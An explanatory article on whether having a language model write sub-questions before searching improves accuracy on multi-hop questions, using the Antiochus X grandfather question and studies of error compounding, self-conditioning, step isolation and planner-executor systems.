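# Planning before retrieval: does splitting a question into sub-questions make language models more reliable on multi-hop tasks?

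## What does it mean to plan before searching?

Planning before retrieval is a technique for answering complicated questions with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model breaks the user's question into simpler sub-questions and writes them out before it starts searching a document collection or the web. The main alternative is to search immediately and choose each new search based on what the last one returned. Researchers have built many systems of both kinds, mostly for questions whose answers depend on several facts found in different places.

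They call these multi-hop questions. A hop is one step from a known fact or document to the next fact the answer needs. Usage varies a little: *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts the separate texts a reader has to bring together and ignores the number of inferences. Either way of counting gives two hops for this question:

*Who is the maternal grandfather of Antiochus X Eusebes?*

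Antiochus X was a Seleucid king of Syria in the 90s BC. His mother was probably Cleopatra IV of Egypt, whose father was Ptolemy VIII. Someone searching for Antiochus's maternal grandfather needs Cleopatra's name before they can look up her father. She is the bridge entity, the unnamed person, place or thing that a searcher must identify before making the next hop.

Ptolemy VIII is probably the right answer, but no ancient source names the king's mother. The historian Auguste Bouché-Leclercq took her to be Cleopatra IV, whom the king's father, Antiochus IX, married in 114 BC, while John D. Grainger holds that she was an earlier wife whose name is lost. The question comes from a published test set, and *ParallelSearch* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives its reference answer as Ptolemy IX Lathyros. He was Cleopatra IV's brother and first husband, so the reference answer looks like a mistake,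 and a system that got both hops right would be marked wrong.

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, produced questions of this type by using a rule to join pairs of linked records from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, Abraham Lincoln's mother was Nancy Hanks Lincoln and her father was James Hanks, so Lincoln's maternal grandfather was James Hanks. They kept such a question only if the text about the first person mentioned the bridge entity, here Nancy Hanks Lincoln, and did not contain the final answer, so reading about Lincoln alone is not enough to answer it.

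Other multi-hop questions have no chain. To find out whether Claude Monet or Camille Pissarro is older (an example from Zhao and colleagues), a system needs two birth dates, which it can look up in either order or at the same time because neither depends on the other. It can therefore write a complete plan before the first search, whereas a plan for the Antiochus question has to leave a blank for the result of an earlier search.

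### The parts of the system

A language model learns to produce text by training on a very large body of it, and it can answer many questions from what it absorbed. But its knowledge is limited to that training, and when it lacks a fact, it may give a false one that reads just as well. A retriever is a search component that takes a query and returns the passages that match it best. Zhao and colleagues used one that returned three passages per query, in most of their tests from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

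Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, combines the two, so the model answers from passages the retriever has fetched for the question. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), describes the standard form as a fixed pipeline that retrieves once and then writes, and cannot go back for what the first search missed. A search agent is a language model that issues its own searches. Search-R1, a 2025 agent that Zhao and colleagues took as their starting point, writes some reasoning, sends a query, reads the results, and repeats these steps until it gives an answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate working before it answers. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Such a model may sketch a plan in its working without being asked.

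Two training methods recur in the experiments. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example outputs, such as good sets of sub-questions that people or a stronger model wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Zhao and colleagues gave one point for a final answer that exactly matched the reference and none otherwise. They also added other rewards, including one for splitting questions that divide into independent parts and leaving others whole.

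An ablation is an experiment that removes one component to measure what it contributes. When Zhao and colleagues removed that splitting reward from the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the share of exactly correct answers on comparison questions like the one about the painters fell from 65.6% to 63.6%. But the model still split 91% of those questions without the reward, so the two-point drop measures the effect of the reward and doesn't show how much splitting itself helps.

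### Four ways to arrange the searching

A designer can combine these parts in at least four ways. The table shows the first step of each on the Antiochus question.

| Arrangement | What it does first |
|---|---|
| One search on the whole question | Sends the question to the retriever exactly as the user typed it |
| Step-by-step search | Searches for the mother of Antiochus X, with nothing on paper about what comes next |
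| Plan-first search, fixed plan | Writes "1. Who was the mother of Antiochus X? 2. Who was the father of [answer 1]?" and will carry out both lines as they stand |
| Plan-first search, revisable plan | Writes the same two lines, but may change line 2 once it has the result of line 1 |

A single search on the whole question has to work without the mother's name. Mishra and colleagues write that what the later steps need depends on intermediate deductions, and that a single pass of retrieval cannot resolve this dependency. The retriever matches words and meanings, and the question gives it only "Antiochus X Eusebes" and "maternal grandfather" to match. In a run that Zhao and colleagues published, their agent at one point sent exactly this query and got back two passages about Antiochus X and one about his father. The two about Antiochus X named Cleopatra IV as his possible mother, but no passage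 named her father.

That run shows step-by-step search going wrong on the same question. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after RL training, first searched for who Antiochus X was. The first passage it received described him as the son of Antiochus IX "and perhaps his Egyptian wife Cleopatra IV". Cleopatra IV was the bridge entity, but the agent did not use her name and searched for the whole question instead. The first passage from that search described historians' dispute over whether the mother was Cleopatra IV or an unnamed earlier wife, and the agent did not use this either. It concluded that Antiochus IX, whom it had found to be the king's father, must also be his maternal grandfather.

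The same system correctly answered a question with the same structure, about when the father of John V, Prince of Anhalt-Zerbst, died. It searched for the father, found Ernest I, then searched for Ernest's death and answered 12 June 1516. Step-by-step search can therefore complete a two-hop chain without a plan. In the Antiochus run, though, the agent had no written reminder of the second hop. A written plan would have included a step to find the father of whoever the mother turned out to be. We can only guess whether that would have corrected the run, and Zhao and colleagues chose both cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often either outcome occurs.

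Systems with fixed and revisable plans treat the word "perhaps" differently. A system with a fixed plan fills in the blank with Cleopatra IV, looks up her father and reports Ptolemy VIII. The plan has no line for the doubt about the mother, so the answer will probably omit it. A system with a revisable plan can add a line, for example to look up which other women historians have proposed. Mishra and colleagues include this sort of replanning, triggered by a new observation, among the feedback loops of an agentic system.

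They formally describe the agent as choosing each action based on a memory that begins as the user's question and grows with every passage and intermediate conclusion. In step-by-step search, all of that memory can shape the next query. Under a fixed plan, the sub-questions come from the original question alone, and later evidence can only fill in blanks in them. A revisable plan also starts from the question alone, but its remaining steps can change in response to what the searches find.

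Some designs also divide the work between a planner, which writes the sub-questions, and an executor, which searches for the answers. These can be separate models or one model in two roles, and this division is separate from the choice among the four arrangements. A real system can move between rows of the table from one question to the next, so the labels describe a particular run better than a product. For example, the agent that Zhao and colleagues trained writes both sub-questions at once when comparing two things, but usually goes one step at a time when the question is a chain.

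### What "more reliable" can mean

Reliability, in its simplest sense, is accuracy. When two systems are given the same questions, the more reliable one answers more of them correctly.

A user who may ask a question more than once also wants the same correct answer each time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same system can answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose two systems each average 70% correct. One answers the same 70% of questions correctly every time. The other has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly on each run, so its chance of answering a given question correctly five times in a row is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. An accuracy score does not distinguish them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails on repeated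 attempts at the same task. It treats the consistency of the agent's path and costs separately. An agent that fails every time would also count as consistent, so outcome consistency alone does not show whether a user will keep getting the correct answer.

Reliability can also mean that errors are easy to notice. The failed run's answer, "Antiochus IX Cyzicenus", looks plausible by itself because he was a Seleucid king of about the right date. But anyone who reads the working can see at once that the model has made him the maternal grandfather of his own son. A method that exposed such errors would be useful even if it produced just as many of them, provided that somebody reads the working.

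Most of the published evidence concerns accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' main results are typical. They cover exact matches with the reference answer, then how often the agent split a question, how long it took and how many turns it used. Mishra and colleagues criticise the field's dependence on static answer scores and want evaluators to judge the whole search. Good evidence on consistency and on noticeable errors is scarcer, and a gain in accuracy does not establish an improvement in either.

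The question about accuracy is whether writing sub-questions in advance lowers the failure rate when the model, retriever and search budget are the same, and if so, for which questions.

Each of those conditions rules out a way of getting a misleadingly good result. The budget matters because a planning system can score higher simply by reading more. A plan with two sub-questions and three passages for each gives the model six passages, while a single search gives it three. Zhao and colleagues found that raising the number of passages per query from one to ten improved exact-match scores by roughly 6% and 7% on two benchmarks, with no change to the way the agent planned. A better retriever can also make planning look more effective than it is.

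Comparisons also need to hold the model constant, which is less obvious, because the same instruction to split questions can help one model a lot and not help another. Zhao and colleagues added such an instruction to two 7-billion-parameter versions of Search-R1 and changed nothing else. The version built on an instruction-tuned model, which had already been trained to follow requests, split 98% of the comparison questions in one test, and its accuracy rose from 47.6% to 57.3%. The version without that prior training split only 19%, and its accuracy fell from 62.4% to 61.7%.

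Training makes the effect of planning even harder to isolate. Their own fully trained agent also beat the instruction-tuned Search-R1 on chained questions, by 37.4% to 31.1% on one benchmark, although its reward discouraged it from splitting those questions up front. RL had evidently taught it something besides splitting. Any comparison of two separately trained systems includes some effects like this, so a gap between them is weak evidence about planning unless an ablation supports it.

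Most of the controlled experiments used open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The results are good evidence about those models, but the strongest systems of late 2026 could have lower failure rates.

The type of question matters as much as the conditions. Planning may affect reliability differently for the Monet and Pissarro question, where the model can write all the sub-questions before it searches, than for the Antiochus question, where half of them depend on a name that historians dispute.

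## Why do long chains of reasoning fail, and which failures could a plan prevent?

A system that answers a four-hop question can go wrong at any of four steps, and a single mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and nothing corrects a mistake, the whole chain succeeds with probability p^n.

A chain's success rate, p^n, falls to a level s when n = ln(s)/ln(p). A system that gets 99% of its steps right therefore falls to a 50% success rate after ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69, steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They call this number of steps the horizon length and point out that it rises very steeply when p is close to 1. A system that gets 99.9% of its steps right reaches about 693 steps, so an improvement that looks trivial on a test of single steps allows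 chains ten times as long.

A multi-hop question requires a short chain of reasoning, but each step is hard. Each hop needs a suitable query, a retriever that returns the right passage, and a correct reading of that passage. Getting all three right 99% of the time would be very good. At 80% per hop, the chance of getting through four hops is 41%.

### What would a plan have to achieve?

Planning changes this calculation because the plan may be wrong, and because a right plan may make each step easier. Let d be the probability that the plan is right, q the probability that a step succeeds under a right plan, and m the number of steps in the plan. If a wrong plan always leads to a wrong answer, the chance of success is d × q^m. This table uses invented figures to show how d, q and m together affect the chance of success.

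| Case | Calculation | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No plan, four hops | 0.80^4 | 0.41 |
| Plan with four steps | 0.90 × 0.88^4 | 0.54 |
| Plan with one superfluous step | 0.90 × 0.88^5 | 0.47 |
| Plan that makes the steps no easier | 0.90 × 0.80^4 | 0.37 |
| No plan, but some failed steps retried | 0.88^4 | 0.60 |
| Plan with four steps, some failed steps retried | 0.90 × 0.933^4 | 0.68 |

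The four-step plan does better because the higher chance of success at each step outweighs the one-in-ten chance that the plan is wrong. One unnecessary sub-question removes half of the gain, and a second would remove nearly all of it, leaving an overall chance of success of 0.42. If planning doesn't make the steps easier, it only adds the risk of a wrong plan.

When the plan has no superfluous steps, m equals n, and the model is equally likely to succeed with or without planning when d × q^n = p^n, or d = (p/q)^n. In this example, d = (0.80/0.88)^4 = 0.68. On the simplest reading, p is the chance of both choosing the next query well and carrying it out, while q is the chance of carrying it out once the planner has chosen it. Then p/q is the chance of choosing the next query well, 0.91 here, and 0.68 is the chance of doing so four times in a row. Planning helps if the model is more likely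 to write all the sub-questions correctly at the start than to choose them all correctly one at a time.

That standard is easy to meet for the question about Monet and Pissarro, since neither birth date affects how to search for the other. It is harder to meet for the Antiochus question, because a step-by-step system can use the first passage when choosing the second query.

The last two rows let the system correct some mistakes. It notices half of its failed steps and tries each of those once more. With the plan, step success rises from 0.88 to 0.88 + (0.12 × 0.5 × 0.88), or 0.933, and the chance of a correct answer rises to 0.68. (The 0.68 matches the break-even figure only by coincidence.) Without a plan, retrying raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.41 to 0.60. In this example, noticing and retrying half of the errors helps more than having the plan. An experiment that compared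 a plain system with one that had both checking and planning would count the gain from checking as part of the plan's effect.

Whether agents notice half of their errors depends on the agent and the task. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on two benchmarks where an agent uses software tools over many turns. The model made at least one error in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on the other, and it had limited ability to recover without help. The agents in *When to Intervene?* (2026) did better. After recovering from one error, they recovered from 57% of later errors, and from 76% when the later error was of the same type.

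### Do steps fail at a constant rate?

The formula also assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, which is a fairly good first approximation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covered 10,664 runs by various models on tasks of increasing length and found that success declined geometrically, as p^n predicts. The rate of decline depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the model. It was steepest in a cipher task, where one wrong edit early in the task ruins everything after it.

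Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found a similar pattern for tasks graded by how long they take a person. A constant failure rate per minute of human working time fitted the results well. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 64% of two-hour tasks.

According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), later fits show the failure rate falling as a task goes on, and Ord now thinks that a constant rate is probably wrong. But according to the same paper, a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if the rate never changed within any task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the questions in a test have steps that succeed 99% of the time and the other half have steps that succeed 80% of the time. At the first step,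 10.5% of runs fail. By the fifth step, most runs on the hard questions have already failed, so only 6.7% of the surviving runs fail, even though the failure rate for each kind of question is the same as before. A benchmark that mixes two-hop and four-hop questions, or famous and obscure subjects, can likewise make an agent appear to get more reliable as it works when it doesn't.

### What happens when someone else supplies the plan?

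Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common English words. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. In the notation above, d was 1, so every failure came from q.

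Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, had to answer without written reasoning because the researchers had switched off its thinking mode. It was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. A constant failure rate could produce that result only if accuracy were about 95% on every turn, including the first, so the model's accuracy per turn must have fallen as the runs went on. In separate tests, the models looked up words and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly, but their accuracy slipped when they also had to keep a running total.

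Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, even though the researchers scored each turn against the model's own previous total so that an old mistake did not count again. Two possible causes were the growing length of the model's context (the text in front of it) and the earlier mistakes in that context. To separate them, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's past answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

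Even when the researchers corrected every past answer, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the record of past answers. Larger models handled length better, but not errors. DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean record, but still got worse when the record contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

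This is different from ordinary error propagation, where a correct step starts from a wrong value. For example, if a search agent names the wrong woman as Antiochus X's mother, a correct search for that woman's father will still produce the wrong man. A search agent can make both kinds of error. Propagation is common in long tasks. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests extended data analysis, attributes 52% of the failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to problems of long tasks, such as forgetting or mishandling earlier results. Across the models tested, the most common of these problems was a correct step built on a wrong earlier result.

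When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason in writing before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because the models' written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Telling models to check their earlier work was much less effective, because the checking used up context and introduced new arithmetic errors.

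The researchers also gave models a long list of words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words. With it, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and adding up a list is an unusually clean task, so the results are weak evidence of how many searches such a model could chain together. They do show that some language models can follow long plans on a task this simple.

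Length still matters for some of the strongest models of late 2026. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code that simulates three-dimensional scenes in which one event causes the next. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. Its score fell much less when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. Sequences with more stages may also be harder in other ways, so these results are weaker evidence about length than results from a task in which every step is alike.

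### How much damage do old errors do?

When an agent's search fails, the query and its useless results stay in the agent's context. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, measured the effect of keeping failed actions in context in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They took unfinished runs by Qwen3-8B and continued each one from the same position with the same number of moves left, changing only the record of what had happened so far. Adding one to three failed actions to that record lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Part of this drop came from the added length, because neutral text of the same length also lowered the success rate, and another 1.9 to 3.8 points of it came from the failures themselves.

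The text that errors leave behind has a real but modest effect on whether a run succeeds, much smaller than a simple comparison of runs suggests. Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of the ALFWorld runs in which it made no errors and 8.2% of those in which it made at least one. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 80.5% and 33.3%. Hard tasks cause errors and also fail for other reasons, so most of each gap probably has little to do with the leftover text.

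A correct reminder can undo some of the damage. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, number a series of records as it processed them. Serval then added ten to one of the numbers in the model's record. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message included the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

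A plan with its blanks filled in also serves as a running reminder of what the system has established. But Serval supplied the true count from outside, whereas an agent writes its own notes and can copy a mistake into them. Other reminders backfired. Listing the codes that the model had already processed made it slightly better at spotting repeats, but its counter, which had never failed without the list, failed in all 20 runs. Repeating the rules of the task before every record led to mistakes in spotting repeats within 25 steps in every run. For a small model without thinking, putting the whole plan back into the context before each search could therefore do harm as well as good.

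### Does it help to isolate each step?

If old errors in a model's context cause new ones, a designer can remove them. Sinha and colleagues kept the open model Gemma3-12B correct for longer by keeping only its most recent turns in context. Dropping older turns is safe for a running total, because only the latest figure matters. In search, a plan lets a designer cut the context further, because an executor can receive only one sub-question with the earlier answer filled in.

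*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that isolates steps by limiting each model call to a single one. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before it answers. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and produced one move and the resulting position.

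MAKER also used voting. For each move, it collected answers until one led every other by k = 3 votes, discarding any that were badly formatted or unusually long. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). An error rate of one in 1,000, roughly what Meyerson and colleagues measured for short answers, then falls to about one in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.1% with voting, while without it a mistake is practically certain.

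Voting helps only if the model's errors differ from one attempt to the next and p is above 0.5. If the model gets a step right only 40% of the time, a majority vote over three attempts lowers that to 35%, because most of the attempts are usually wrong.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested isolation and voting on a puzzle with steps like that. In Checkers Jumping, n red pieces and n blue pieces swap ends along a row of squares, which takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves, or 143 moves for n = 11 and 195 for n = 13. The prompt included a winning strategy, so this too tested execution. Isolating each step generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once. OpenAI's o4-mini made most of the moves almost perfectly, but from n = 12 upwards it got a few of them wrong more than half of the time. It usually miscounted a long row of identical pieces and left one out. Each call started with only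 the position that the previous call had reported, so no later step could restore the missing piece.

The paper's method, LEAD, adds a little context to the isolated steps. It first asks the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all attempts agree. Otherwise, the model works out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made and chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

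| Method | n = 11 | n = 12 | n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated steps | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Isolated steps with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

Starting further back helps because a model may get a hard step right when it reaches that step as part of a longer sequence. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move in the n = 15 puzzle right half of the time when it started from that position, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. This improvement takes many more tokens (word fragments). At n = 13 with o4-mini, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 460,000 for isolated steps and 1.5 million with voting.

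A search system that isolates its executors can get stuck in the same way. On the Antiochus question, the second executor would receive only the name Cleopatra IV, without the "perhaps" that qualified it in the passage, so it could not detect that her place in the family was in doubt. Running the first executor ten times and taking a vote would help only if the runs made different errors, and all ten would probably use the same passage. An executor that also had the original question and the first passage might detect the problem, but its context would be longer and would include any earlier errors.

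### Why do models fail to combine facts they know?

Some chains fail even though the model has every fact it needs. Press and colleagues documented this in 2022 by asking the GPT-3 family of models two-hop questions about celebrities and general knowledge. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of questions that a model gets wrong, out of those for which it can answer both hops separately.

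Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap again in newer models on four kinds of task, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. In the Llama 3 family of open models, the gap shrank from 72% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 39% for the 405-billion-parameter one, with most of the improvement at the smaller sizes. Reasoning models had smaller gaps. The gap was 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. In tests across several languages, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) also found that models answered both sub-questions correctly but missed the two-hop answer in up to 18% of cases.

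Recent models are much better than older ones at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of them and 34% of the three-hop questions. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. These are raw accuracy scores, so some errors may be due to a model not knowing one of the facts. Greenblatt also had to use a workaround because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, and says there is a small chance that the workaround overstates the result.

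In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on small models they trained from scratch on artificial facts. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In these models, the lower layers identified the bridge entity correctly, but for many facts the upper layers had learned only to output an answer the lower layers had already found. The upper layers could look up such a fact about the bridge entity only if training had included it as the second hop of another question. Large commercial models may fail for different reasons.

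Writing down the bridge entity avoids the problem because it turns the second hop into an ordinary one-hop question. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on pairs of invented facts could recall each fact perfectly, but did no better than chance at combining them unless they wrote out their reasoning.

A plan leaves a blank for the bridge entity, which the model later fills in. In step-by-step search, the agent also writes the entity down whenever it puts the name into its next query. The compositionality gap is therefore a good reason to write out intermediate answers, but not to choose the sub-questions in advance.

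### Which of these failures could a plan prevent?

The table applies the main kinds of failure to the Antiochus question.

| Failure | Example | Could a plan prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted hop | The agent finds a parent of Antiochus X and gives that name as the answer | Yes, if the plan includes the missing hop and the executor carries it out |
| Drift | The agent reads about the Seleucid civil wars and keeps searching for those | Often, because the remaining sub-questions are still in writing |
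| Unused bridge entity | A passage names Cleopatra IV, but the next query leaves her out | Often, because the next sub-question has a blank for her name |
| Misreading | The executor takes the passage to mean that some other woman was the mother | No, and a fixed plan passes the wrong name to the next step |
| Missing document | No passage in the collection names Cleopatra IV's father | No, though a revisable plan could try another route |

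Each "yes" and "often" in this table depends on how well the model carries out the plan. Sinha and colleagues gave models the right instruction on every turn, and the models still lost track of the running total.

Misreadings and missing documents also limit even the best possible plan. Suppose, hypothetically, that the collection contains a usable passage for 95% of hops and that the executor reads 95% of those passages correctly. A flawless plan for a four-hop question would then lead to the right answer about two-thirds of the time. To do better, the designer would need more documents, a more accurate reader, or a way to detect failed steps.

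## How does a system turn a question into sub-questions and work through them?

Multi-hop search systems are mostly short programs that call a language model and a retriever in turn. Step-by-step and plan-first systems give the model different text at each step, which affects the mistakes it can make and those it can detect.

### Step-by-step search

At its simplest, step-by-step search is a loop:

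1. Give the model the question.
2. Have it write either a search query or a final answer.
3. After a query, run the search, add the query and its results to the model's context, and return to line 2.
4. After a final answer, or when the model has used up its allowance of searches, stop.

*ReAct* (2022) introduced a method in which the model can write thoughts as well as take actions. A thought is free text whose only effect is to extend the context that the model reads before choosing its next action. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes each ReAct step as a thought, an action and an observation (the result of the action). The possible actions include searching for an entity, looking up a phrase and finishing with an answer.

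This table takes the Antiochus question through the loop. It is a hand-made example of a run that goes well.

| Thought | Query | What the passage says | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother's name comes first | mother of Antiochus X Eusebes | His father was Antiochus IX. His mother was either Cleopatra IV or an earlier wife whose name is lost | The agent takes some other woman for the mother |
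| Probably Cleopatra IV, so her father comes next | father of Cleopatra IV of Egypt | She was the daughter of Ptolemy VIII and Cleopatra III, and married her brother Ptolemy IX | The agent leaves her name out of the query, or picks the wrong Ptolemy |
| Both links are in place, so answer "Ptolemy VIII, probably" | None | None | The agent stops a hop too early, or goes on searching |

The first search could easily return a less helpful passage. Livius' *Antiochus X Eusebes*, a stub on a website about ancient history, lists the king's father, wife and children but not his mother. An agent that received only this page would need to search again, and a careless one might mistake the wife, Cleopatra Selene, for the mother. She was Cleopatra IV's sister, so the next search would still lead to the right man, Ptolemy VIII, despite the mistake. Wrongly picking Ptolemy IX could also go unnoticed, because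 he is the test's reference answer.

When the agent makes the second query, the passage about the disputed mother is still in its context. It can then search for the earlier wife, and it can include "probably" in its final answer.

### Plan-first search

Chen, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Searcher*, give pseudocode for a plan-first system with a planner and an executor. In plain words, it runs as follows:

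1. The planner reads the question and writes two to four sub-questions. It writes #1 for the answer to the first sub-question, #2 for the answer to the second, and so on.
2. The program takes the next sub-question and replaces any placeholder with the answer it has on record.
3. The executor decides whether it can answer from the record alone. If it can, it does so, and the program skips to line 6.
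4. Otherwise the executor writes a query. The program runs the search and discards any passage that it has already fetched for this sub-question.
5. The executor decides whether it has enough information. If not, it writes a different query, up to a fixed number of searches. The searching also ends if a query brings back nothing new. The executor then answers the sub-question.
6. The program adds the sub-question and its answer to the record, and returns to line 2 if any sub-questions remain.
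7. The executor reads the original question and the whole record, and composes the final answer.

If the question is simple, or the planner fails to split it, the program treats the whole question as a single sub-question.

The next table shows this procedure applied to the Antiochus question. The two sub-questions come from Chen and colleagues' trained planner, and the rest is again a hand-made example.

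| Stage | First sub-question | Second sub-question | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the plan | Who is the mother of Antiochus X Eusebes? | Who is the father of #1? | The planner omits a hop or adds a useless one |
| Fill in placeholders | No change | Who is the father of Cleopatra IV? | The program inserts a wrong name |
| Decide whether to search | Yes, since the record is empty | Yes, since the record has only her name | The executor guesses instead of searching |
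| Search | mother of Antiochus X Eusebes | father of Cleopatra IV of Egypt | The retriever misses the right passage |
| Decide whether to search again | No, the passage names a likely mother | No, the passage names her father | The executor settles for a passage like the Livius stub |
| Record the answer | Cleopatra IV | Ptolemy VIII | The executor misreads the passage, or drops the doubt |

The executor then composes the final answer, Ptolemy VIII.

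The record contains the sub-questions and answers but not the passages behind them, so the doubt about the mother is lost once the executor writes "Cleopatra IV". The executor also gives a confidence score with its final answer, and the absence of hedging words is one factor that raises it. An executor that drops the "perhaps" early could therefore give a higher score than one that keeps it.

Guessing at the third stage can do similar damage. Chen and colleagues instruct the executor, when it answers from the record, to give its best inference even if the evidence is incomplete, and to "choose the MOST PLAUSIBLE one" if there are several. The guess then goes into the record in the same form as an answer supported by a passage.

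This procedure makes many more calls to the language model than the step-by-step one. In the example, the plan-first run uses ten calls: one to plan, four for each of the two sub-questions (to decide whether to search, write the query, decide whether to continue, and answer), and one to compose the final answer. The step-by-step run uses three if the model writes each thought and action together. Both run two searches, so an experiment that equalized only the number of searches would still give the plan-first system more model calls.

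Chen and colleagues also publish a complete run on another question, which asks for the continent of the country where Motumua is. Their planner wrote "What is the name of the country Motumua?" and "On which continent is #1 located?" The first sub-question wrongly treats Motumua as a country, when it is an islet in Tuvalu. But the executor's search returned a passage that placed it in Tuvalu, and the executor recorded "Tuvalu". The program replaced #1 with that name in the second sub-question, and the system correctly answered Oceania. An executor can therefore make up for a badly worded plan, contrary to the earlier assumption that a wrong plan always leads to a wrong answer.

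### What makes a plan clean or clumsy?

Chen and colleagues compare their trained planner's sub-questions for the Antiochus question with those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the open model they started from.

| Line | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who is the mother of Antiochus X Eusebes? | The same question |
| 2 | Who is the father of Antiochus X Eusebes's mother? | Who is the father of #1? |
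| 3 | What is the relationship of the answer to #2 to Antiochus X Eusebes? | None |

The untrained model's line 2 only rephrases the original question. It has no placeholder, so the program cannot insert Cleopatra IV's name. The executor reads the record before it writes a query, so it may still use her name, but the sub-question does not require it to.

The user has already given the correct answer to line 3, "maternal grandfather". A system that returned only its last sub-answer would reply with that. APEX-Searcher uses the whole record to answer, so it could still find Ptolemy VIII there, but the extra line would require more model calls and add another chance of error.

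The untrained model also made the opposite mistake of not splitting a question. When asked which country Audofleda's husband came from, it copied the question as its only sub-question. The trained planner asked who her husband was and then which country #1 was from.

A planner can also misread names because it writes its plan before it can look up what they refer to. In a question about whether two films come from the same country, the untrained model split the first film's title, *About A Wife, A Dream And Another...*, at the comma and planned to look up three films. A step-by-step system could make the same mistake, but its first search might reveal it.

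How finely to split a question is partly a matter of choice. *Break It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020) defines a notation called QDMR (Question Decomposition Meaning Representation), in which each step performs one of 13 operations, such as selecting a set of things, filtering it or counting it. In full QDMR, the Antiochus question has three steps: return Antiochus X, return the mother of #1, return the father of #2. The first step is useful for a database, which has to find the right record before it can read a field, but a search engine can look up "the mother of Antiochus X" directly. The paper also defines a coarser version that merges such steps, because having a reading model handle each one separately raises the chance of error. In the coarser version, the Antiochus question has the same two steps as in the trained planner's plan.

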